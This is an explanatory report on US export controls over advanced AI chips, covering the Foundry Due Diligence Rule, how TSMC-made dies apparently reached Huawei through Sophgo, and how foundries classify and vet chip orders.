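# The August 2026 call in Congress to enforce the US rule on chipmakers' customer checks

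## How advanced chips are made and how US export controls reach them

On August 6, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, to confirm that its Foundry Due Diligence Rule still applied. The January 2025 rule requires contract chipmakers to treat advanced chips as restricted AI chips unless the customer or the chip has passed set checks. In May 2025 the department said it would not enforce a companion rule on AI chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule, and Moolenaar feared chipmakers might think this applied to the customer checks too.

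### From design to finished chip

Most companies that sell advanced chips do not manufacture them. A designer such as Nvidia or Apple designs the circuit and sends the design file to a foundry, a company that makes chips from other companies' designs. The best-known foundries are Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and the foundry arm of Samsung in South Korea. US regulations call them "front-end fabricators". Only a few foundries can make the most powerful AI chips, as BIS notes in the preamble to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule (formally *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

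The foundry builds many copies of the same circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, which is then cut into bare chips called dies. A computer maker can't use a die until it has been mounted on a base with electrical connections, enclosed and tested. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), such as Amkor and ASE, specialize in this packaging work, but the foundries TSMC and Samsung also package chips, and both are on the list of approved OSATs that came with the January 2025 rule.

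An AI processor often holds several dies in one package. Logic dies do the calculating, and stacks of memory chips beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), can supply them with data very quickly. The finished package can therefore be much more powerful than any single die from the foundry.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Names like "16 nanometer" or "5 nanometer" once referred to a physical dimension of the transistor, the tiny switch used to build logic circuits. They are now mostly labels, though a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. BIS counts a logic die as advanced if it is made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or a smaller one, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise from the silicon surface instead of lying flat like older ones.

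The other term is the transistor count. Foundries seldom need an exact figure, so BIS gave them a way to estimate it in its February 2025 correction to the same rule. They multiply the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter by the area of the die. A 400-square-millimeter die made on a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter would have an estimated 36 billion. BIS concedes that the true count may be much lower, and it lets a foundry with a borderline case work out the count from the design file with standard verification software. The count for a package with several dies is the sum of the counts for each die.

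### What a foundry can see

A foundry knows a chip's node because it runs the process, and it can measure the die. It is less able to tell what the chip can do, for several reasons that BIS gives in the preamble to the January 2025 rule. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, which customers regard as confidential. Even when the foundry can analyze the file, it is hard to judge the chip's performance from it. And where a separate OSAT does the packaging, the foundry may never see the final product, so a customer can order a die that seems to have modest performance and have another company combine it with others into a package that crosses the legal threshold.

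A foundry can also have difficulty establishing who will use a chip. Its customer is the company that signs the order, and it is normal for that company to resell the chips or design them for a client. To the foundry, such an order can look much like one from a front company, which orders in its own name for a hidden, restricted buyer. According to Moolenaar, the Chinese technology company Huawei obtained millions of dies from TSMC in this way in 2023 and 2024, through the chip designer Sophgo. BIS had reported "persistent efforts" to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

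### BIS and its legal tools

The legal basis for these export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act authorizes the president to regulate exports of technology and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The department's rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). One part, the Commerce Control List, describes the controlled items, each under a short code. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090.

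Besides shipments out of the United States, the regulations cover "reexports", which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. Most dealings between an Asian foundry and its customers fall into these two categories.

A license requirement means that an item may not go to a given place or party without BIS's permission. It can come close to a ban, depending largely on how BIS reviews applications. BIS decides some applications case by case and reviews others under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal. In January 2026, BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review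 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The regulations also contain license exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if it meets the conditions.

Some license requirements depend on the destination. For these the EAR sort countries into lettered Country Groups, of which a handful matter here:

- D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The group follows the State Department's own embargo list: BIS took Cambodia out of D:5 in February 2026, after the State Department had lifted its embargo. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately ("Macau or D:5").
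- D:1 and D:4 are wider groups of countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology respectively.
- A:1 and A:5 consist largely of US allies and partners that belong to international export control arrangements. Taiwan is in neither, and the January 2025 rule adds it by name wherever it gives those groups easier treatment.

Since November 2023, the license requirement for advanced chips has depended on where the receiving company is headquartered as well as where the chips are sent. Shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia need a license, just as shipments to its parent in China do. BIS reaffirmed this in May 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

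Other requirements depend on the recipient. Exporters need a license to send specified items to the companies, institutes and people on the Entity List, wherever they are. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that foundries would need a license to make chips for them or for "parties acting on their behalf". On paper, this already covered a front company for a listed firm, but the list contains only the names BIS knows, and a newly founded front company is not among them.

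BIS issued both the Foundry Due Diligence Rule and the AI Diffusion Rule as interim final rules. US agencies normally publish a proposal and collect comments before adopting a rule. The 2018 act exempts BIS from that sequence, so it can put a rule into force and take comments afterwards. An interim final rule binds companies like any other rule until BIS amends or removes it. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule took effect on January 16, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with its new requirements until January 31, and comments stayed open until March 14.

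### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The EAR reach TSMC's plants in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. This is a family of rules that put a product made abroad under US jurisdiction if its maker used certain US technology to produce it.

The version for advanced computing chips dates from October 2022. Roughly as BIS describes it, a foreign-made chip must be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. A single important machine on the production line can be enough to meet the plant condition. The chip must also meet the performance threshold and be bound for a place or party that the rule covers. At first that meant China. The destination scope is now worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in its November 2026 regulation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues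 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The production test excludes few, if any, of the most advanced chips, because BIS says nobody can make them without US technology, software and tools. A die that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Singapore can therefore need a US license even if it never passes through the United States. Whether a chip under US jurisdiction needs a license still depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it.

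US export controls also reach goods made outside chip foundries, as a June 2026 case shows. According to Miller & Chevalier, two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch made sensor products and automotive software in plants that used semiconductor manufacturing equipment and microcontrollers. That equipment was the direct product of US technology or software and a major component of the plants. Because Bosch also knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, a foreign direct product rule aimed at listed companies required US licenses for the German-made goods, which Bosch did not have. BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million and partly blamed a compliance team that was too small to handle the rule when it appeared in 2020.

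Liability in the Bosch case depended on what the company knew. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes having reason to know. In a July 2025 enforcement action, BIS alleged that Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip design software, had reason to know that a Chinese customer was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

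So a foundry cannot safely ignore warning signs about a customer. BIS publishes a list of these "red flags", which oblige an exporter to make inquiries and, if the answers do not settle the matter, to ask BIS for advice or apply for a license. But a competent front company avoids raising most of them. BIS conceded in January 2025 that its red flags, technical guidance and Entity List entries had not fully enabled foundries to tell whether a chip fell under 3A090.

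### Which chips count: entry 3A090.a

Entry 3A090 covers chips for processing data, including graphics processors and custom AI accelerators. BIS rewrote it in October 2023 after learning that some chips below the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Since then, paragraph 3A090.a has covered the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b has covered a tier below them.

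The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic calculation in running a neural network. Manufacturers' datasheets by convention count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is therefore the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the bit length, the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and multiplying by bit length puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale.

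A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which has a TPP of 300 × 16, or 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP (600 × 8). If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Packaging matters because TPP is added up across all the processing units in an integrated circuit. Two dies that each perform 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second have a TPP of 2,400 each, but 4,800 when packaged together.

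3A090.a also covers smaller chips with high performance for their size, if they have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimeters of these dies has a density of 6.0 and falls under 3A090.a. If the same chip had 500 square millimeters, its density would be 4.8 and it would fall under 3A090.b.

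The controls also depend on a chip's intended use. A chip that is not designed or marketed for data centers falls outside both paragraphs if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. If its TPP is 4,800 or higher, it stays on the list, but some license exceptions are available for it.

For a foundry, the weak point in this definition is that it relies on the designer's own figures. The entry takes the peak rate to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its product literature, and for a chip made to order, that means in effect the designer. Suppose a chip can perform 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 5,120. If the designer declares 280 trillion, the declared TPP is only 4,480, and the chip is outside 3A090.a on paper unless the density test covers it. The foundry may have no right to analyze the design file and may never see the finished package, so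 it has little evidence to contradict the designer.

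## How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei, 2020 to 2024

### The 2020 restrictions on Huawei

Huawei used to buy from TSMC openly. TSMC made the original version of Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910, on a process called N7+, according to *Featured Report Analysis* by TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders only after Washington tightened the rules in 2020 (Fortune, 2024).

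The US tightened its export rules on Huawei in two steps. The first, which took effect on May 15, 2020, put a foreign-made product under US jurisdiction if it was the direct product of certain US technology and a listed Huawei company had designed or produced it, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*. TSMC then needed a license to make chips Huawei had designed, but Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies.

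BIS closed most of that gap in August 2020 with a second rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the rule barred non-US companies from supplying covered foreign-made goods to a listed Huawei company, or in a transaction to which one was a party. The rule also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates outside the United States, because the interagency committee that manages the list had found reasonable cause to believe that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the restrictions. An outside company ordering on Huawei's behalf was much harder to list in advance.

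The Huawei restriction also applies only to companies that "knowingly" supply the specified items, as the law firm Covington (2020) notes. A foundry may therefore not have broken the rule if a customer deceived it and it had no reason to know better.

In October 2022, the US began requiring a license to send AI chips above a performance threshold to anyone in China, whether or not Huawei was involved. When a Chinese designer placed an order, TSMC therefore had to consider both whether Huawei was behind it and how powerful the chip was.

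### Sophgo's orders and the checks on them

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. It was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders with TSMC. In his August letter for the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar dates the exports to 2023 and 2024 and says Sophgo ordered the chips as if they were its own products. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, puts the purchases at about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*).

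An order like this had to pass several checks, and a false statement could get through each of them:

1. The foundry compared the names on the order with the Entity List. Sophgo's name was not there, and a hidden buyer's name does not appear in the paperwork.
2. It then had to decide, from the designer's own figures, whether the chip fell under 3A090. If those figures were low enough, even a Chinese customer needed no license on performance grounds.
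3. From October 2023 a foundry also had Red Flag 19, a warning sign that BIS introduced for cases in which the customer's figures might be wrong. If the product contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, it probably needed a license, whatever the customer said about it.
4. Finally, the foundry had to consider who would use the chip. If a red flag led it to ask, a customer that had lied about the specifications could lie again.

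Red Flag 19 was the only one of these checks designed to work against a lying customer, but it had two weaknesses. It did not cover chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, although BIS concluded in January 2025 that such chips could still meet the 3A090 threshold. Its test also required high-bandwidth memory, which is added during packaging, so a foundry delivering bare dies might never see it.

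The public record does not show which false statements, if any, Sophgo made to TSMC. Moolenaar wrote in his letter that before 2025, Chinese companies or their front companies "could simply lie" about a chip's specifications and its end user. BIS wrote that misrepresentation by designers was "not hypothetical", but it named no company at that point.

An honest description of the die would probably have stopped the order. Patel and colleagues report that a Huawei computer with 384 Ascend 910C processors performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 780 trillion per processor. Each 910C contains two compute dies, so each die contributes about 390 trillion. Its TPP (trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length) is therefore 390 × 16, or roughly 6,250. On these figures, a single die is well above the threshold of 4,800 that has applied since the 2023 revision.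 Either the declared performance was much lower than this or TSMC did not apply the threshold to the die, but the published evidence does not show which.

### The discovery in October 2024

TechInsights brought the case to light by taking apart Huawei hardware; none of these checks had done so. On October 22, 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had opened at least one of Huawei's top AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B chip made by TSMC. The people who described the teardown asked for anonymity because the teardown report was not public.

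TSMC had supplied Huawei legally until 2020, so a TSMC die in a Huawei product did not by itself prove a violation. The die could in principle have been old stock, but the link to Sophgo made that unlikely. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC matching the one on the 910B, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Reuters said in its October 27 story, carried by The Edge Malaysia, that it could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei's product.

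TSMC confirmed part of this in its annual report for 2024. It disclosed that in October 2024 it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities about a possible diversion. TSMC wrote that "one type of its customer's chip" might have gone to a restricted entity or into such an entity's product, but it did not name Sophgo or Huawei. This is the best first-hand evidence available, because the teardown report is private and the reports of a match rest on anonymous sources.

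The news site The Information reported on October 18, 2024, that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had supplied Huawei directly or indirectly with AI and smartphone chips. In November the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were at 7 nanometers or below and could be used for AI, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). As Reuters described it, the order applied to shipments to China, so it would not cover a front company that took delivery elsewhere. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule followed in January 2025 and applied worldwide.

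### What is known about Sophgo's role

In a statement on October 27, 2024, quoted by Asia Times, Sophgo said it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had never broken US export control law. It also said that the Commerce investigation was unrelated to Sophgo or its product, and that it had given TSMC a detailed investigation report.

Later reporting contradicts one part of that statement. By April 2025, Reuters's sources were describing the Commerce investigation as an inquiry into TSMC's work for Sophgo. An ordinary resale would also not easily explain a match between the dies. The Ascend is Huawei's own processor, and a foundry makes chips from the customer's design file. If the dies do match, the design file for Sophgo's order probably came from Huawei or someone working with it. This is an inference, and it leaves open whether Sophgo dealt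 with Huawei directly or through an intermediary.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List on January 16, 2025, the day the Foundry Due Diligence Rule took effect. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covers 16 companies, most of them in the Sophgo group. Fourteen are in China and two, Sophgo Technologies Pte. Ltd. and PowerAir Pte. Ltd., are in Singapore. Suppliers now need a license to send these 16 companies anything under US jurisdiction, including chips that a foundry in Taiwan made with US technology. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

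BIS gave narrower reasons for the listing than many later accounts of the case suggest. In the notice, it said the 16 companies supported the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programs, supplied Chinese public security agencies, and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". It did not say that a diversion had taken place, and it did not have to prove one. The committee can list a company by majority vote if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to US national security or foreign policy interests. In its announcement, BIS said that Sophgo and other AI companies on the list were acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's own chip production, which is a different accusation from working for Huawei.

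Two members of Congress have made stronger claims in letters. Moolenaar states as fact that Sophgo is Huawei's "front company". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in July 2026 of an "intermediary shell entity". That term fits Sophgo poorly if it means a company with no business of its own, since BIS described the group as a supplier to Chinese public security agencies. Neither letter includes shipping records, payments or contracts that would show how the dies moved. The public record does not show which company took delivery from TSMC, in which country, or who packaged the dies.

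SemiAnalysis believes that Sophgo was not Huawei's only route to TSMC. In April 2025 it mentioned a rumor, which it said it could not verify, that another intermediary was still obtaining TSMC wafers for Huawei. In September it wrote that it believed Huawei was using shell companies to have networking chips made at TSMC, and that Huawei had also gotten a data-center processor made there on a 5-nanometer process (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). These are networking and general-purpose chips, so the Huawei restriction would matter more for them than the AI chip threshold would.

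### How many dies

Neither TSMC nor the US government has published a count of the chips that reached Huawei. The usual figure of nearly three million comes from two outside estimates published within about a week of each other in April 2025. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had "likely ended up with Huawei". SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million dies. In September it put the figure at "more than 2.9M" and said this stock had sustained Huawei's AI chip production through 2024 and 2025.

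Patel and colleagues say that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 Ascend 910B processors and 1.05 million 910Cs. The sum works if a 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two:

800,000 + (2 × 1,050,000) = 2,900,000

This arithmetic does not account for dies that fail during packaging, so the number of working processors would be somewhat lower. SemiAnalysis credits its charts to its own data-center model and has not openly published how it calculated the 2.9 million figure. At $500 million for 2.9 million dies, Sophgo would have paid about $170 per die.

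SemiAnalysis also claims that the US government, TechInsights and others have obtained 910B and 910C processors and found TSMC dies in every one. If true, this supports the view that the diversion was large, since dies from a small diversion would be unlikely to appear in every sample. But the article does not give the number of processors they examined.

The two estimates agree closely, but it is unclear whether they are independent. The figures used in Congress provide no further evidence, because Moolenaar cites SemiAnalysis for both the "millions" of dies and the $500 million, and Warren's "potentially millions" is based on Reuters. The true number could differ from the estimates by several hundred thousand without contradicting any public statement by TSMC or BIS.

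### The investigation of TSMC

In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Its anonymous sources based this on the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. A maximum of $1 billion implies transactions of about $500 million. Eight days later, SemiAnalysis published the same amount for Sophgo's wafers. That figure may be independent confirmation, or SemiAnalysis may have calculated it from the reported penalty.

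Reuters had reported only a possible fine, but some accounts have treated it as settled. Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", only twice what it had "profited". That implies a profit of $500 million, but $500 million is what Sophgo paid for the wafers, before subtracting TSMC's costs.

Past cases suggest that the maximum penalty is a poor guide to what a company will pay. Seagate, a US maker of hard disk drives, agreed in 2023 to a $300 million penalty for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. The penalty was roughly 27% of the drives' value, and the same proportion of $500 million would be about $135 million. Bosch's $36 million penalty covered shipments from September 2020 to September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised "a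 dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" in March 2025, and Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, called the reports about TSMC chips "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing.

The department could rely on either restriction. A case under the Huawei restriction would have to address what TSMC knew or had reason to know, while a case based on the chip's performance could be made without showing a link to Huawei. Heim argues on the second basis that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China because the design was for AI, and that the risk of diversion was a further reason to refuse. His argument is strongest for orders from November 2023 on, when the license requirement began to depend on where the customer was headquartered. For earlier orders, the place of delivery could matter, and Sophgo had a Singapore company by the time BIS listed the group.

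TSMC says that it is committed to complying with the law and has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Its annual reports also give reasons why a foundry might not notice a diversion. In the report for 2024, TSMC says that it has only a limited view of who ends up using its chips. In the report for 2025, it adds that controls often depend on performance characteristics that foundries "may not be able to verify independently", and warns investors that it could be found in violation if a customer's product turns out to have needed a license. BIS had accepted much of this argument in January 2025. That might weigh in TSMC's favor, but it does not address Heim's point that this particular design should have been recognizable as an AI chip.

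Export penalty cases usually begin with a "proposed charging letter", in which the department lists the alleged violations, their value and the basis for a fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. As of early December 2026, more than two years after TSMC reported the possible diversion, there was no public sign of a charge against it or a settlement, and the department had not publicly accused it of knowing that its chips would go to Huawei. TSMC said in its annual report for 2025 that it was still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information, and it listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. In August 2026, Moolenaar still referred to a "potential" $1 billion penalty.

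## What the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 requires

When Sophgo placed its orders, a foundry could accept a customer's own figures for a chip unless it had reason to doubt them. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires a foundry to treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip until a company that BIS considers reliable has vouched that it is not one, and an ordinary customer does not qualify.

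The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and foundries and OSATs had to comply from January 31. Shipments already on their way that day could continue under the old terms if they arrived by March 3. On February 14, BIS published a correction that fixed one line of entry 3A090 and reprinted the text of the presumption.

### The presumption

The rule covers advanced logic chips, which are those made at the 16/14 nanometer node or below or with non-planar transistors. BIS defines "16/14 nanometer" by the 2016 edition of an industry roadmap rather than by the names foundries give their own processes. By 2025, foundries had been making chips of this generation in volume for about ten years. These chips include processors for phones, cars and network equipment, most of which have nothing to do with training AI models. BIS accepted that the definition would cover many low-risk orders, so it included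 three ways to overcome the presumption.

A foundry or OSAT that wants to ship such a chip must assume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centers. Without the second assumption, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 would fall outside 3A090.a if it were meant for some other use, and a designer could avoid the controls by describing a small AI accelerator as a chip for game consoles.

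This presumption concerns what the chip is. It is separate from the "presumption of denial" that BIS applies to some license applications, and it does not affect how BIS will decide an application. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must meet all the license requirements for 3A090.a, which apply worldwide under a separate section of the regulations that the AI Diffusion Rule had amended a day earlier. Even a delivery from a foundry to a packaging plant in the same country can then need a license.

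In the January text, the license table in entry 3A090 applied the worldwide requirement to everything "except 3A090.a", the opposite of what BIS intended. BIS corrected the line in February and confirmed that the worldwide requirement had applied to chips covered by the presumption since January 31.

Only foundries and OSATs have to apply the presumption. A distributor that later resells the chip classifies it by its actual performance. Finished computers that contain the chip fall under other entries, which the presumption does not cover. BIS therefore expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or an OSAT.

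### Designers whose figures a foundry may accept

A foundry can still rely on a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer. The datasheet, or a similar statement, has to give the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and those figures have to put the chip outside 3A090.a. The foundry then doesn't need to count transistors, and the chip can be any size.

The list of approved designers began with 33 companies. It includes the main US designers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet, and companies that design chips for their own products, such as Apple and Tesla. Several are defense contractors, including Raytheon and L3Harris. Only seven are based outside the United States: MediaTek and Realtek in Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi in Japan, and Infineon, NXP and Nokia in Europe.

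The End-User Review Committee, which includes several US agencies, chose these companies. BIS says the committee considered each company's record of complying with export controls, any doubts about who owned it, how long it had been buying advanced chips, and whether it could guard against diversion. Other companies can ask to join the list by emailing BIS a request for an advisory opinion. An applicant must describe its ownership and any links to governments or armed forces. It must also list the advanced chips it expects to work on, with their performance and uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

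The committee will not consider a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reasons that such a company could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information. A refusal creates no new license requirement, and the applicant can reapply.

Authorized designers do not need individual approval. Under the January 2025 text, a designer had this status if it met three conditions:

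- Its headquarters were in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5.
- It was not located in Macau or a D:5 country and had no ultimate parent with headquarters there.
- It had agreed to give the foundry the information that the foundry must report to BIS.

BIS argued that the governments of these places share the US interest in preventing diversion, and that companies there are less likely to misstate a chip's specifications. Chip designers there also account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most orders could go ahead without a license.

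The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant this easy access to be temporary. After April 13, 2026, a designer would have kept authorized status only if it had applied for approved status, and then only for 180 days after applying. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31, 2026, to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers.

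Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told S&P Global (2026) that the change let designers from allied countries keep their status without worrying about the 180-day limit. S&P Global reported that others saw it as a tacit admission that BIS had fallen behind. BIS's remark about processing time fits that reading, although the agency did not publish the size of any backlog.

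The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the extension also differs from the rule itself on when the 180 days start. The summary gives December 31 as the deadline for applications, after which applicants may have authorized status for 180 days. The rule counts the 180 days from the date of each application. Read literally, it would remove the status at the end of 2026 from a designer that had applied in May and was still waiting for an answer, while a designer that applied on December 31 would keep it until late June 2027.

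Approved or authorized status helps even with a chip that actually falls under 3A090.a. The foundry then needs a license unless a license exception applies, and BIS restricted two of those exceptions to 3A090.a chips from approved or authorized designers. One, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, covers shipments to private companies that will develop, produce or store the chips, provided they are neither located nor headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. As written, it would let a foundry in Taiwan send Nvidia's dies to a qualifying packaging company in Malaysia without applying for a license.

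### Chips that pass on their transistor count

A designer that is neither approved nor authorized cannot overcome the presumption with its own attestation. The foundry can still overcome it by packaging the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attesting that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. If an OSAT packages the die, it must be on BIS's approved list and make the same attestation.

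The list of approved OSATs began with 24 companies. BIS looked for companies that already handled advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then vetted each one with the other export control agencies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, counted six South Korean companies on the list, including Samsung. It reported that the main users of the transistor test were small designers that had not obtained approved status.

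For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit rises in later years:

| Shipment completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit given |
| 2029 and later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS does not explain the gap in 2028. Read literally, the limit would fall back to 30 billion transistors that year, probably because of a drafting mistake. BIS also gives no reason for the increases, but ordinary chips tend to gain transistors with each generation, and a package without HBM is less likely to be a data-center AI processor.

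Only transistors on advanced logic dies count toward the limit of 30 billion, so memory stacks are excluded. On a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, the limit allows about 333 square millimeters of logic. On a newer process with twice that density, it allows half the area.

The transistor test determines only whether a chip falls under 3A090.a, so the foundry still has to consider 3A090.b, the Entity List and any red flags. As first written, the rule let a foundry use the test for a designer based anywhere, including China. BIS narrowed these options in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains.

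In all other cases, the foundry may not rely on what the customer or end user says about the chip's classification. The paragraph containing this ban has a serious misprint. It directs foundries to presume that chips "below 30 billion transistors" fall under 3A090.a, which would cancel the transistor test. BIS clearly meant "exceeding", the word used in the preamble, but it reprinted the mistake in the February correction.

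### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

A foundry has to vet its authorized designers and report on them to BIS. The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is always the worrying answer. Some questions check whether the company is what it claims to be, covering signs such as a missing website, an invalid address, or corporate filings that show only a few employees at a supposedly large company. Others check the company's name, address and senior staff against the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties.

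The foundry must also state on the form whether any of the company's parents or subsidiaries has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. It must then state whether the order is too large for the company, and whether the company is paying more than the market price or using money from an unrelated firm in a third country. For each "yes", the foundry must write down how it resolved the problem. BIS treats an unresolved "yes" as a red flag.

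A front company can easily answer some of these questions by setting up a website and an email address in its own name. It would find it harder to explain an order far too large for its size, or engineers who also work for a listed company.

Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the completed form, the designer's contact details, the product names and the quantities sold. The first report was due on May 31, 2025. It should have covered sales from either January 15 or January 31, as the preamble and the rule text give different dates. Later reports are due about a month after quarters that end in July, October, January and April. BIS gave the job to foundries because only a few of them can make 3A090.a chips, while there are far more of the designers and OSATs they work with.

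The report covers chips that fall under 3A090.a or are presumed to, but the rule does not make clear whether this still includes a phone processor once the designer's datasheet has overcome the presumption. A cautious foundry would include it, since the preamble ties a designer's authorized status to the foundry's reporting.

BIS expected the new request and reporting provisions to produce 1,704 submissions and take 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes per submission. That looks low for a form that requires a foundry to check corporate records and ownership. BIS also expected 375 more license applications a year. The public cannot judge how well the vetting has worked, because BIS has not published the forms or reports. In her July 2026 letter for the Senate Banking Committee, Warren asked for those submitted since May 2025.

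The rule requires neither the form nor the reports for unlisted designers whose chips pass the transistor test. BIS therefore receives regular reports on designers based in allied countries, but not on little-known companies elsewhere that order smaller chips.

### Three invented orders

Suppose a US company on the approved list orders a network processor with an estimated 45 billion transistors and wants an unlisted OSAT in Malaysia to package it. The datasheet gives a TPP of 800, which is below 3A090.a's lowest TPP threshold of 1,600, so the chip's performance density makes no difference. The foundry can accept the datasheet and ship the dies. It doesn't have to count transistors, use an approved OSAT, fill in the vetting form or report the sale. If the same company orders an AI accelerator whose datasheet gives a TPP of 9,000, the chip falls under 3A090.a, and the foundry needs a license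 or a license exception.

Suppose a small Malaysian start-up orders a camera chip with a die of 100 square millimeters, on a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimeter. The estimated count is 10 billion. Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so the start-up cannot be an authorized designer, and its datasheet cannot overcome the presumption even if it is accurate. An attestation from the foundry would do so if the foundry packages the chip itself, as would one from an approved OSAT that packages it. If the start-up insists on an unlisted packaging company, the foundry needs a license, even though the chip has only a third of the permitted transistors.

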